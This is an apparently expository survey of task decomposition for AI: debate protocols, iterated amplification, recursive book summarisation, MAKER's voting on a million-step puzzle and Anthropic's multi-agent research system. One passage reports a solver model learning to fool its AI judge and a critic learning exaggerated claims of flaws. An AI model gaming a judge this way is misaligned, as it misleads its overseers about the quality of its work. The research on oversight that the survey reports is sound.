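Suppose the prover presents the 1,024 claims from the earlier example, only one of which is false. The estimator can assign each claim a 99.9 per cent probability of being true, while also judging that exactly one of them is false. These probabilities are consistent and imply that the conclusion is false. The prover gains only if it finds a claim whose probability is noticeably wrong, and it knows no better than the estimator where the mistake is, so on average it earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's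 average reward for wrong answers close to zero, using not much more computing power than the prover.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct argument of 1,024 steps. It gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and says that exactly one is wrong. The honest prover can then show only that one step deserved 100 per cent instead of 99.9, which again gains it almost nothing. So the honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion holds even if a few steps are wrong, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10.

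Suppose that 200 of 300 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority did. Critics would have to overturn 50 of the 200 favourable studies, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20 per cent, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Stability also affects how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. The number is on the order of ρ raised to the number of levels of division. If each claim divides into ten subclaims that must all be right, ρ is 10, and three levels require about 1,000 debates. The bottom of the tree also has 1,000 steps, so the protocol saves nothing compared with checking steps at random. With ρ equal to 2, about eight debates would be enough, ignoring constants. Many mathematical proofs fail if a single step is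 wrong, and for mathematical subclaims Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean instead.

The guarantees have other conditions too:

- The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, as well as the original question.
- Each division must produce only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computing power grows about eightfold with each one. The prover would therefore have to group the 300 drug studies into a handful of bundles, and the argument from the bundles would have to be stable in its turn.
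- The human must judge the smallest claims correctly.
- The results hold on average over many questions, so a wrong answer can still win a particular debate.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but builds it using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Training would have to find it in some other way.

Three researchers found an error in how the original version of the result defined stability, and they became co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

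Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced the protocol. If no stable argument is available, the estimator can still resist false claims, but the prover may get no credit for true ones. Barnes, commenting on the post, therefore didn't think the protocol should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Barnes pointed out that the original question was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to avoid being fooled without also rejecting correct arguments that happen to be long and fragile. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

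Attempts to train AI systems this way are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou used shallow trees and no deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation. They don't regard their results as refuting the protocol.

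Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe an experiment at Google DeepMind. One model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and an AI judge decided whether each solution was right. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The critic also learned to write in bold and capital letters about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write to keep accuracy from collapsing. The judge read the whole exchange, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who see only one step.

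## Models trained on their own divided work

Ought and the debate researchers divided arguments to judge them, whereas two OpenAI projects, published in 2018 and 2021, divided work to train a model on it. The OpenAI projects are the only early experiments that used a tree of weak workers to train a model stronger than the workers. The first is in the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei that introduced iterated amplification. It was still the only paper that had implemented the method when *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) reviewed the field nine months later.

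### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the model in training X and the expert who divides questions H. Their "Amplify" is the same thing as Hubinger's Amp(M). Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system picks a question at random. H answers it after putting a fixed number of subquestions to X, and the system records everything H did.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H. It learns which subquestion to ask next and how to turn the replies into an answer.
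3. H′ then takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer directly.

The imitator H′ reduces the number of examples H must supply, because learning to divide questions and combine replies takes thousands of examples, while X needs millions. As X improves, H′ receives replies unlike those in its training examples, so H must keep supplying new ones throughout training. Producing each stored answer takes three to ten calls to both models, but the system reuses each answer about ten times, so training takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training.

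### Thirteen moves around eight boxes

One of the puzzles, permutation powering, is small enough to work by hand. Eight numbered boxes each hold a card with the number of the box to open next. Box 1 sends you to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 5, and 5 back to 1. If you start at box 1 and make 13 moves, where do you end up?

H can look at one card at a time. To make an even number of moves, H asks X where half that many moves lead, then asks where the same number of moves leads from there. For an odd number, H does this for one fewer move, then makes the last move by looking at a card. For 13 moves from box 1, H asks where 6 moves lead (box 6), then where 6 moves lead from box 6 (box 8), and looks at the card in box 8, which gives box 3.

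At the start of training X answers at random, so H's answer to this question is worthless. But H can answer questions about two or three moves by looking at cards, without X's help. X trains on those answers, and H can then use X to answer questions about four to seven moves. To follow six moves from box 1, for example, H asks X where three moves lead (box 2) and where three more lead from there (box 6). Once X has learned those answers, H can answer questions about 8 to 15 moves, and so on. The full puzzle has 64 boxes and questions of up to 63 moves, which X learns to answer at the fifth level. Someone who divided a 63-move question all the way down would look at 63 cards, whereas the trained model answers it in one pass.

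Mistakes can also pass from one level to the next. Suppose X gets one per cent of the two- and three-move questions wrong and copies H's answers perfectly on longer questions. Each longer question depends on two shorter ones, so if the mistakes are independent, about 2 per cent of the answers at the second level are wrong, and about 15 per cent at the fifth. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly from one level to the next. To limit the damage, H returned a question mark instead of an answer when the replies to its subquestions were inconsistent.

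### Learning almost as fast without the answers

The other four puzzles work in similar ways. The last column shows how many times the system consulted H during the whole of training.

| Puzzle | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k moves from x lead? | Make half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
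| Wildcard search | What do all the table entries matching a pattern such as 0??1?? add up to? | Replace the first ? with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Each of several separate networks has one labelled point. Which label belongs to x's network? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

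For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples with correct answers. X learned the puzzles nearly as well with no correct answers beyond the small facts H could look up, and needed only modestly more training steps. Supervised learning used at least several hundred times as many correct answers as X's training used examples of H's work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the aim as matching supervised learning with less information, not beating it.

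This result shows that a model can train toward a target that its own copies help produce, and that training can stay stable without an outside score. It is much weaker evidence about dividing work, because a hand-written program played the part of H, the human. OpenAI said that a human would have introduced complications and that it planned to add one later.

The puzzles are also unusually easy to divide. Evans and colleagues point out that each puzzle breaks into smaller puzzles of the same kind, and that a fresh model learned each puzzle. A question about public transport divides into questions about costs, risks and passengers, which call for different knowledge. X can only help with subquestions it has learned to answer, so training would have to include all these kinds of question. Covering them takes no effort in permutation powering, because every subquestion is a shorter permutation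 question. For a transport plan, the designers would have to work out in advance what people were likely to ask.

The method for one of the five puzzles hardly divides the problem. To find the first step of a shortest path, H asks X for that same step instead of asking an easier question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. Comparing the two suggestions improves on X's guesses.

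Training a model on the results of divided work might not produce a good model, even if the division is perfect. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large numbers, which anyone can divide into single-digit multiplications and additions. Some small neural networks can't learn to multiply large numbers in one pass even from correct answers, so training them on divided work won't help. The tree of subtasks can grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem, and no training method can always fit that much work into a single pass.

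### Summarising a book in pieces

The second project used language tasks and involved people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens (a few pages) at once, so none could read a novel in one go.

A fixed program split each book into sections of around 600 tokens, preferably at paragraph or chapter breaks, and the model summarised each section. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary remained. An average book had about 200 sections and 20 second-level summaries, usually with two more levels above them. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then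 seven totalling 692 words, then a final summary of 116 words.

People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and further training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. The same model wrote the summaries at every level, and its inputs at the higher levels were summaries that earlier versions had written.

People needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than an hour to summarise it. Writing one summary in the tree, or comparing three, generally took 10 to 15 minutes, so each piece of training data took less than a fiftieth as long. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, the same people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

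However, dividing the work saves labour only because the model fills in the rest of the tree while a person works on one piece of it. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading and summarising one 600-token section takes a person about six and a half minutes. Doing all 200 sections by hand would take almost 22 hours, before any work on the higher levels, while one person can read and summarise the whole book in 13 hours.

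The saving also depends on trusting the model's earlier work. Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. If the model had confused two characters at a lower level, a faithful summary of that mistake would get a good score. They would have preferred to let people consult the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it mainly because the model couldn't read that much text either, and because it would have made the task harder for people.

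### How good the summaries were

Wu and colleagues tested the finished system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Training had relied on quicker judgments that didn't require reading the whole book, so the test shows whether those judgments taught the model to summarize whole books well.

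In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 per cent. The average human summary got about a 6. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single piece of the tree, because the final summary contained the mistakes from every level below it. Non-fiction did better than fiction. The six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating.

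Training on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. A model that trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 sections and the summary that combined them) did about as well on whole books as one that trained on the whole tree, so people may not need to supervise every level. But the final model that Wu and colleagues trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suggested several reasons, including that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries underneath were incoherent, so the training signal got worse towards the top. They also couldn't rule out a bug.

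### What the sections left out

In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The model had only a short passage and wrote that this was a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. In OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself.

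Wu and colleagues let the model see the section it was working on along with as many of its summaries of earlier sections as would fit. This helps with names and events introduced earlier, but not with a detail that only becomes important later, such as a clue in a mystery. It also doesn't help when a theme, such as a growing resentment between two characters, builds up from many moments that are each too minor to survive the first round of summarising. Ought's judges had the same problem with evidence scattered through a film review.

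People who had read the books reported other problems, most often that the model confused characters and credited them with things others had done. Its summaries tended to be lists of events with no account of what the story was about, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out the fact that he became president.

A side experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much it helps workers to know what their work is for. They checked the final summaries for answers to 100 questions about books and films, and ordinary summaries contained a correct answer to 10. They then ran the whole tree again for each question, telling the model at every step to answer that question or summarise whatever was relevant to it. This time, 29 of the 100 had correct answers. The sample is small and the researchers judged the answers themselves, but the score nearly tripled without the model being any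 more capable. Under the strict standard for self-contained subtasks, a worker shouldn't need to know the purpose of the whole, but here it was very useful because a summariser has to decide what to leave out.

A more flexible division might have recovered some of the lost information. The fixed program didn't allow questions, but with them, a worker that came across an unexplained character in chapter two could have asked a copy that had read chapter one who the character was. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to divide a book might solve some of the problems, though perhaps not the problem of themes that build slowly.

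### How much of factored cognition they tested

| Condition | Puzzles (2018) | Books (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Small budgets | Held: one pass per question | Held: a few pages at a time |
| Self-contained subtasks | Held | Often failed, because the meaning of a passage depended on the rest of the book |
| Message-only contact | Held | Mostly held, but workers also saw summaries of earlier sections |
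| Workers choose the division, at every level | Failed: a program chose it, though it applied at every level | Failed for the same reason |
| Parts a human can check | Held, but no human checked them | Held, though people checked summaries only against the summaries below |

The puzzle column doesn't show that in the 2018 set-up each copy of X received the whole puzzle (all 64 boxes and their cards) along with its small question, while H, which divided the questions, saw only one card at a time. The usual concern in factored cognition is that workers know too little, but in these experiments the manager had the narrow view. This suited the puzzles, because H could follow the halving rule without knowing what was in the boxes. It is less clear that anyone could divide a hundred-page design document well after reading only a few lines of it.

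The model also used information from outside the messages. Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, and it still wrote "Voldemort" where the text said "you-know-who". In a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel, it mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. A person tracing such a mistake back through the tree would find nothing in the text to explain it.

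In the 2018 project, X learned to do the group's work in a single pass, but no people were involved. People supplied the training signal in the 2021 project, but nobody trained a single model to go straight from a book to its summary. That would have needed a far longer context window and saved little computation, since reading the sections took most of it. Neither project ran the whole amplification loop with people in it or tested whether a person or a model can find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before.

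Wu and colleagues divided books because they were too long for their models, a problem that has since largely gone away. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used models that accept a million tokens, enough for *The Count of Monte Cristo* at close to 600,000. *Attention Flows* (2026) gave nine models whole novels of up to 488,101 tokens, and the smallest of the nine had 7 billion parameters, against 175 billion in the largest model that Wu and colleagues trained. Dividing texts is still common for longer material, and *Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses repeated summarising as a baseline because coding agents compress their histories in much the same way.

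Ou and Lapata (2025) found in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeatedly merging summaries can still amplify models' made-up claims. Giving the model relevant passages from the original alongside the summaries produced consistently better results on legal documents and stories, which supports letting people go back to the source, as Wu and colleagues wanted.

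Researchers have also started to train models to divide up the work. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write subquestions that guide another. There has been less progress on Wu and colleagues' question of how people could supervise work too large for them to judge directly. Methods for doing this are known as scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

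## A puzzle of a million steps, one move per agent

When every step of a long task must be right, small error rates add up, as they did in OpenAI's algorithmic puzzles. In November 2025, a team from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin presented MAKER, a system that corrects mistakes by voting on every step. Each worker makes a single move in a puzzle and then stops, an even smaller task than Ought had in mind.

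Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

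MAKER starts a new model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy with two parts:

- If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Each call returns the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program copies both into the next prompt. No call sees any earlier reasoning. This helps because models become less accurate per step as a task goes on, and are more likely to make mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context window, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Making the model larger doesn't remove the second effect.

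MAKER is a chain of workers like Ought's relay, but without the relay's growing notes. Each worker needs only the previous move and the positions of the 20 disks, written as a list of 20 numbers.

### Voting until one answer leads

If each call had a 99 per cent chance of choosing the right move, about 10,500 of the 1,048,575 moves would be wrong, and a single wrong move ruins the solution. MAKER therefore makes several calls for each move and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other answer. If k is 3 and the first three calls agree, no more calls are needed.

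To see how much this helps, suppose each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer. (If they give different answers, the wrong votes split and the right answer wins more easily.) Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead gives a sequence in which the right answer wins. The losing sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, and the winning sequence has the reverse, so the losing one is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. Every losing sequence has exactly one such partner, so the odds of the whole vote going wrong are also ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. When these odds are small, they are almost the same as the probability of an error.

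With p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | less than 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
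| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% | 4.08 |

Increasing the lead from three to four takes a third more calls and raises the chance of success from 34 to 99 per cent.

The last column follows from the fact that each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, here 0.98, so a lead of k takes about k/0.98 votes. To solve a puzzle of s steps with probability t, the required lead is roughly

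k ≥ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up to a whole number.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. A puzzle 100 times as long, with over 100 million moves, would need a lead of five instead of four for the same 99 per cent chance of success, and about 125 times as many calls.

### Why one move per call

This arithmetic depends on the pieces being tiny. A call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and two calls would rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so votes would hardly ever accumulate behind one answer. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of a reliable solution rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Dividing the work therefore helps MAKER mainly by making mistakes cheap to correct.

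Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, was wrong 0.22 per cent of the time. At that rate, a lead of three gives a better than 95 per cent chance of a perfect solution, at a projected cost of about $3,500. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token but was wrong 36 per cent of the time, so the run would have needed a lead of 29 and cost about $41,900. In the full run with gpt-4.1-mini, MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right.

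MAKER's third component, besides single moves and voting, discards replies that show signs of confusion and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies longer than 750 tokens and replies in the wrong format, including any whose position didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one such reply, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. This gave it three legal moves where, under the strategy, there should have been exactly one, and it repeatedly tried to resolve the contradiction until it reached the length limit.

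An earlier version of the software tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding them worked better, mainly because it reduced the number of moves on which the first two calls were both wrong.

### When every vote makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that the calls voting on a move err independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move was wrong both times. But the sample was too small to rule out rare moves that the model always gets wrong. If one move in 100,000 were like this, a sample of 10,000 would miss all such moves nine times out of ten, while the full puzzle would contain about ten of them, any one of which would make the solution fail.

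One move in the full run came close to going wrong. On step 10,241, the right answer took 18 votes to get three ahead, so at least eight of the 18 calls were wrong. If mistakes were independent and happened 0.22 per cent of the time, this would almost never happen. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The two replies gave different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong vote.

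In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked for a puzzle where this problem would be common. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour. With 12 pieces of each colour, the solution takes only 168 moves. But on a few of those moves, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and voting makes such errors more likely. If each call is right 40 per cent of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong one 77 per cent of the time, and voting until one leads by ten does so 98 per cent of the time. With one move per call and a required lead of three, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour and 16 per cent of puzzles with 12.

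Pushkin and Abbé did better by giving each call more to do. Whenever the calls disagreed about a move, the system asked for eight moves in a row, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and voted using these overlapping sequences. This solved 56 per cent of the puzzles with 12 pieces of each colour and 76 per cent with 13, using four to five times as many tokens. On GPT-5.2's hardest move in a larger puzzle, calls that started at that move got it right half the time, but calls that started two or three moves earlier got it right every time. A single move was therefore too small a piece, because the model needed some of the surrounding work to get it right reliably, even though the position in principle contained everything required.

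Pushkin and Abbé didn't include MAKER's filter for bad replies, and they say it's unclear how much it would help with errors like these. It might have helped a good deal. The most common mistake they describe is losing a piece from a long run of identical pieces, which makes the row too short. A program could catch that by counting, much as MAKER's program checked for all 20 disks. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it passes right answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If counting the pieces passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, it raises the share of right answers from 40 per cent to 87 per cent. That is enough for voting, which needs calls that are right more than half the time. The check itself only needs to pass right answers more often than wrong ones, but somebody has to know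 what to check.

Using several different models might also make the votes more independent. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models failed on largely different moves. On knowledge questions, however, models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures this overlap in advance and uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose how many votes to require.

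### GPT-3's arithmetic

MAKER also had an advantage over earlier experiments, because its steps didn't get harder as the puzzle grew. The rate of wrong moves stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. *A Preliminary Exploration into Factored Cognition with Language Models*, from EleutherAI, a research group best known for its open language models, tested GPT-3 on steps that did get harder. GPT-3 was asked to work out nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either in one go or by writing out each intermediate step, starting from the innermost bracket.

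Writing out the steps, rather than answering in one go, raised accuracy from 15 to 66 per cent with one level of nesting, from 4 to 39 per cent with two, and from 2 to 17 per cent with three. If each extra level had only repeated the first level's failure rate, accuracy would have been 44 per cent with two levels and 29 per cent with three, so the individual steps were getting worse too. The share of malformed replies, many with unbalanced brackets, rose from under 5 per cent to 46 per cent. EleutherAI counted those replies as failures. MAKER would have discarded them and asked again, but with nearly half the replies malformed, that would have taken many more calls.

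A second test came closer to factored cognition. EleutherAI defined a series of functions, each of which calls the previous one twice. It used one prompt to ask GPT-3 which simpler function values it needed, and another to ask it to combine them. Accuracy was 22 per cent at the first level, 5.7 per cent at the second and 0.9 per cent at the third, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and zero without dividing the problem. Some worked examples in the printed prompt have wrong arithmetic (one gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38), which probably lowered accuracy.

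On harder word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 never got more than 22 per cent right, close to the 20 per cent it would get by guessing. The model had to see which relation applied, for example that distance is speed times time, before it could divide the problem into parts. EleutherAI thought the need for this kind of conceptual leap was one reason GPT-3 failed.

### A plan that came with the prompt

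MAKER avoided this difficulty because Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. A few lines of code that follow the same strategy can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and Pushkin and Abbé cite evidence that models which fail to carry out long puzzles by hand can write such programs. Each move also has one right answer, so the system can count identical replies. Ought's judges often disagreed about the same step and had no single right answer to converge on. MAKER therefore shows that a million agents can reliably carry out a decomposition they are given, but it doesn't test whether they can find one.

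Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and plans) from execution (carrying them out). Experiments often mix the two, which makes it hard to see why a model failed, so they fixed the strategy to study execution alone. They add that models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. This defence is fair for a test of execution, and the result was far from obvious in 2025, when leading models couldn't keep going for a few hundred moves. Cognizant likewise describes MAKER as executing a known plan, and says the next step is dividing up planning and idea generation.

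In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the agents divide the work and then divide the pieces again, neither of which the agents in the Hanoi puzzle could do. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to five levels deep, then solved the pieces and voted on how to put them together. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95 per cent of six-digit multiplications right, beating a single agent on both. But the model had surely seen the method for long multiplication many times in training, so the agents only had to recall a good division. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide finely enough, or where finding the division would take too much computation.

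They also argue that tiny steps would make AI systems safer. An agent that sees only one small step is easier to audit and confine, and several agents working on the same step without contact would have a harder time cooperating on something harmful. Ought wanted self-contained subtasks for a similar reason, but the Hanoi puzzle doesn't test this argument, since no agent had anything to gain from a bad move. A person could audit any one move in about ten seconds, but auditing them all would take more than 2,900 hours.

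## A research assistant that sends out subagents

MAKER's agents followed a strategy that people had written into every prompt, whereas in Anthropic's Research feature the model decides how to divide the work for each question. The feature lets Claude search the web and a user's own documents. Anthropic launched it in April 2025 and explained how it works that June in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. One of the example questions asks for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. There are 65 such companies, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. Boards tend to have around ten members, so a complete answer needs about 650 names from dozens of websites.

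### One question from start to finish

The system handles a question in six steps:

1. A lead agent reads the question, works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The window held 200,000 tokens, and the software cut off anything beyond that, so an unsaved plan could vanish halfway through the job.
2. The lead agent writes a brief for each of several subagents, usually three to five, and starts them together. For the board question, a brief might name 13 companies and ask for a list of directors with a source for each.
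3. Each subagent runs searches in its own context window, using the results of one search to choose the next.
4. Each subagent sends back a condensed report. *Anthropic Context Engineering* gives 1,000 to 2,000 tokens as a common length.
5. The lead agent combines the reports. If something is missing, it can start more subagents or change its approach.
6. A separate citation agent goes through the finished answer and the source documents, and matches claims to sources.

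If it takes 10,000 tokens of web pages to find out who sits on one company's board, a single agent would have to read 650,000 tokens to cover all 65 companies. That is more than three times what its context window could hold, and the agent would have to visit the companies one after another. Five subagents with 13 companies each would read 130,000 tokens apiece, which fits, and the lead agent would receive perhaps 10,000 tokens. When Anthropic tried the question, the lead agent and its subagents found the right answers, but a single agent searching slowly and sequentially didn't.

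### What the gain cost

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic published this percentage but not the two scores. If the test has a maximum score, the single agent can't have got more than about 53 per cent of it, because the team's score would otherwise exceed the maximum. In that case, the test consisted largely of questions that a single agent did badly on. Using such questions is a sensible way to develop a research tool, but the result is weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions.

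The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. The cost probably rose by less, since Sonnet 4 was the cheaper model. This is the baseline problem again. Beating one agent with about a quarter of the tokens is enough for a round of amplification, but it doesn't show a company whether dividing the work was the best use of the extra money.

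Anthropic's analysis of a different test suggests that much of the gain came from the extra reading. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent. The number of agents isn't one of the three factors. Anthropic thought multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. It added that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

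The division can still be useful, because one agent with a 200,000-token window had no good way to use 650,000 tokens. It could have worked through several windows, leaving itself notes between them, but Anthropic didn't report how well that would have worked. Simon Willison, a programmer who had wondered why anyone would run several prompts when one careful prompt usually produces something useful, wrote in a 2025 blog post that Anthropic's account had persuaded him. The account gives a good reason to use subagents for questions too big for one window. For questions that fit in one window, the evidence has to come from controlled comparisons, which researchers have since run.

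### Why searching divides well

Anthropic found the biggest advantage on what it calls breadth-first questions, which involve following several independent leads at once. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, explains that the board question suits this design because no subagent makes a decision that the others have to follow. A subagent looking up the directors of one software company doesn't need to know what the others learned about other companies. Anthropic warned that the design fits poorly where all the agents need the same context or depend on each other's work, and it put most coding in that category.

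Searching also involves throwing away nearly everything you read, and Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes the essence of search as compression. In the example above, 650,000 tokens of web pages shrink to 10,000 tokens of reports. OpenAI's book summariser compressed its material even more and lost a good deal that mattered, because the meaning of a passage often depended on a later one. A search for directors' names loses much less, because a name on one company's website doesn't change its meaning depending on what another company's website says.

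The lead agent can also easily tell when a list is incomplete, for example by counting 64 companies when there should be 65. For an open-ended question, such as why a policy failed, a report that misses the most important cause may look just as complete as one that includes it, and the lead agent never sees the pages that would show otherwise. Anthropic's human testers noticed a related problem with early versions of its agents, which tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search results over better sources lower down, such as academic papers. Anthropic then added guidance about source quality to the prompts.

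Less surprisingly, running three to five subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

### Briefs that were too short

At first, the lead agent wrote briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others ran duplicate investigations of supply chains in 2025. The briefs didn't specify which shortage or years to cover, or which part of the question each subagent should take, so the subagents repeated some work and left gaps elsewhere.

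People given that brief would probably duplicate less of each other's work, because people differ. Subagents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions are likely to try the same approach first. The "copies of yourself" in Ought's thought experiment would have this problem too, so whoever divides the task has to tell the copies how their jobs differ.

Anthropic's fix was to teach the lead agent what a brief should contain:

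- an objective
- the format of the answer
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
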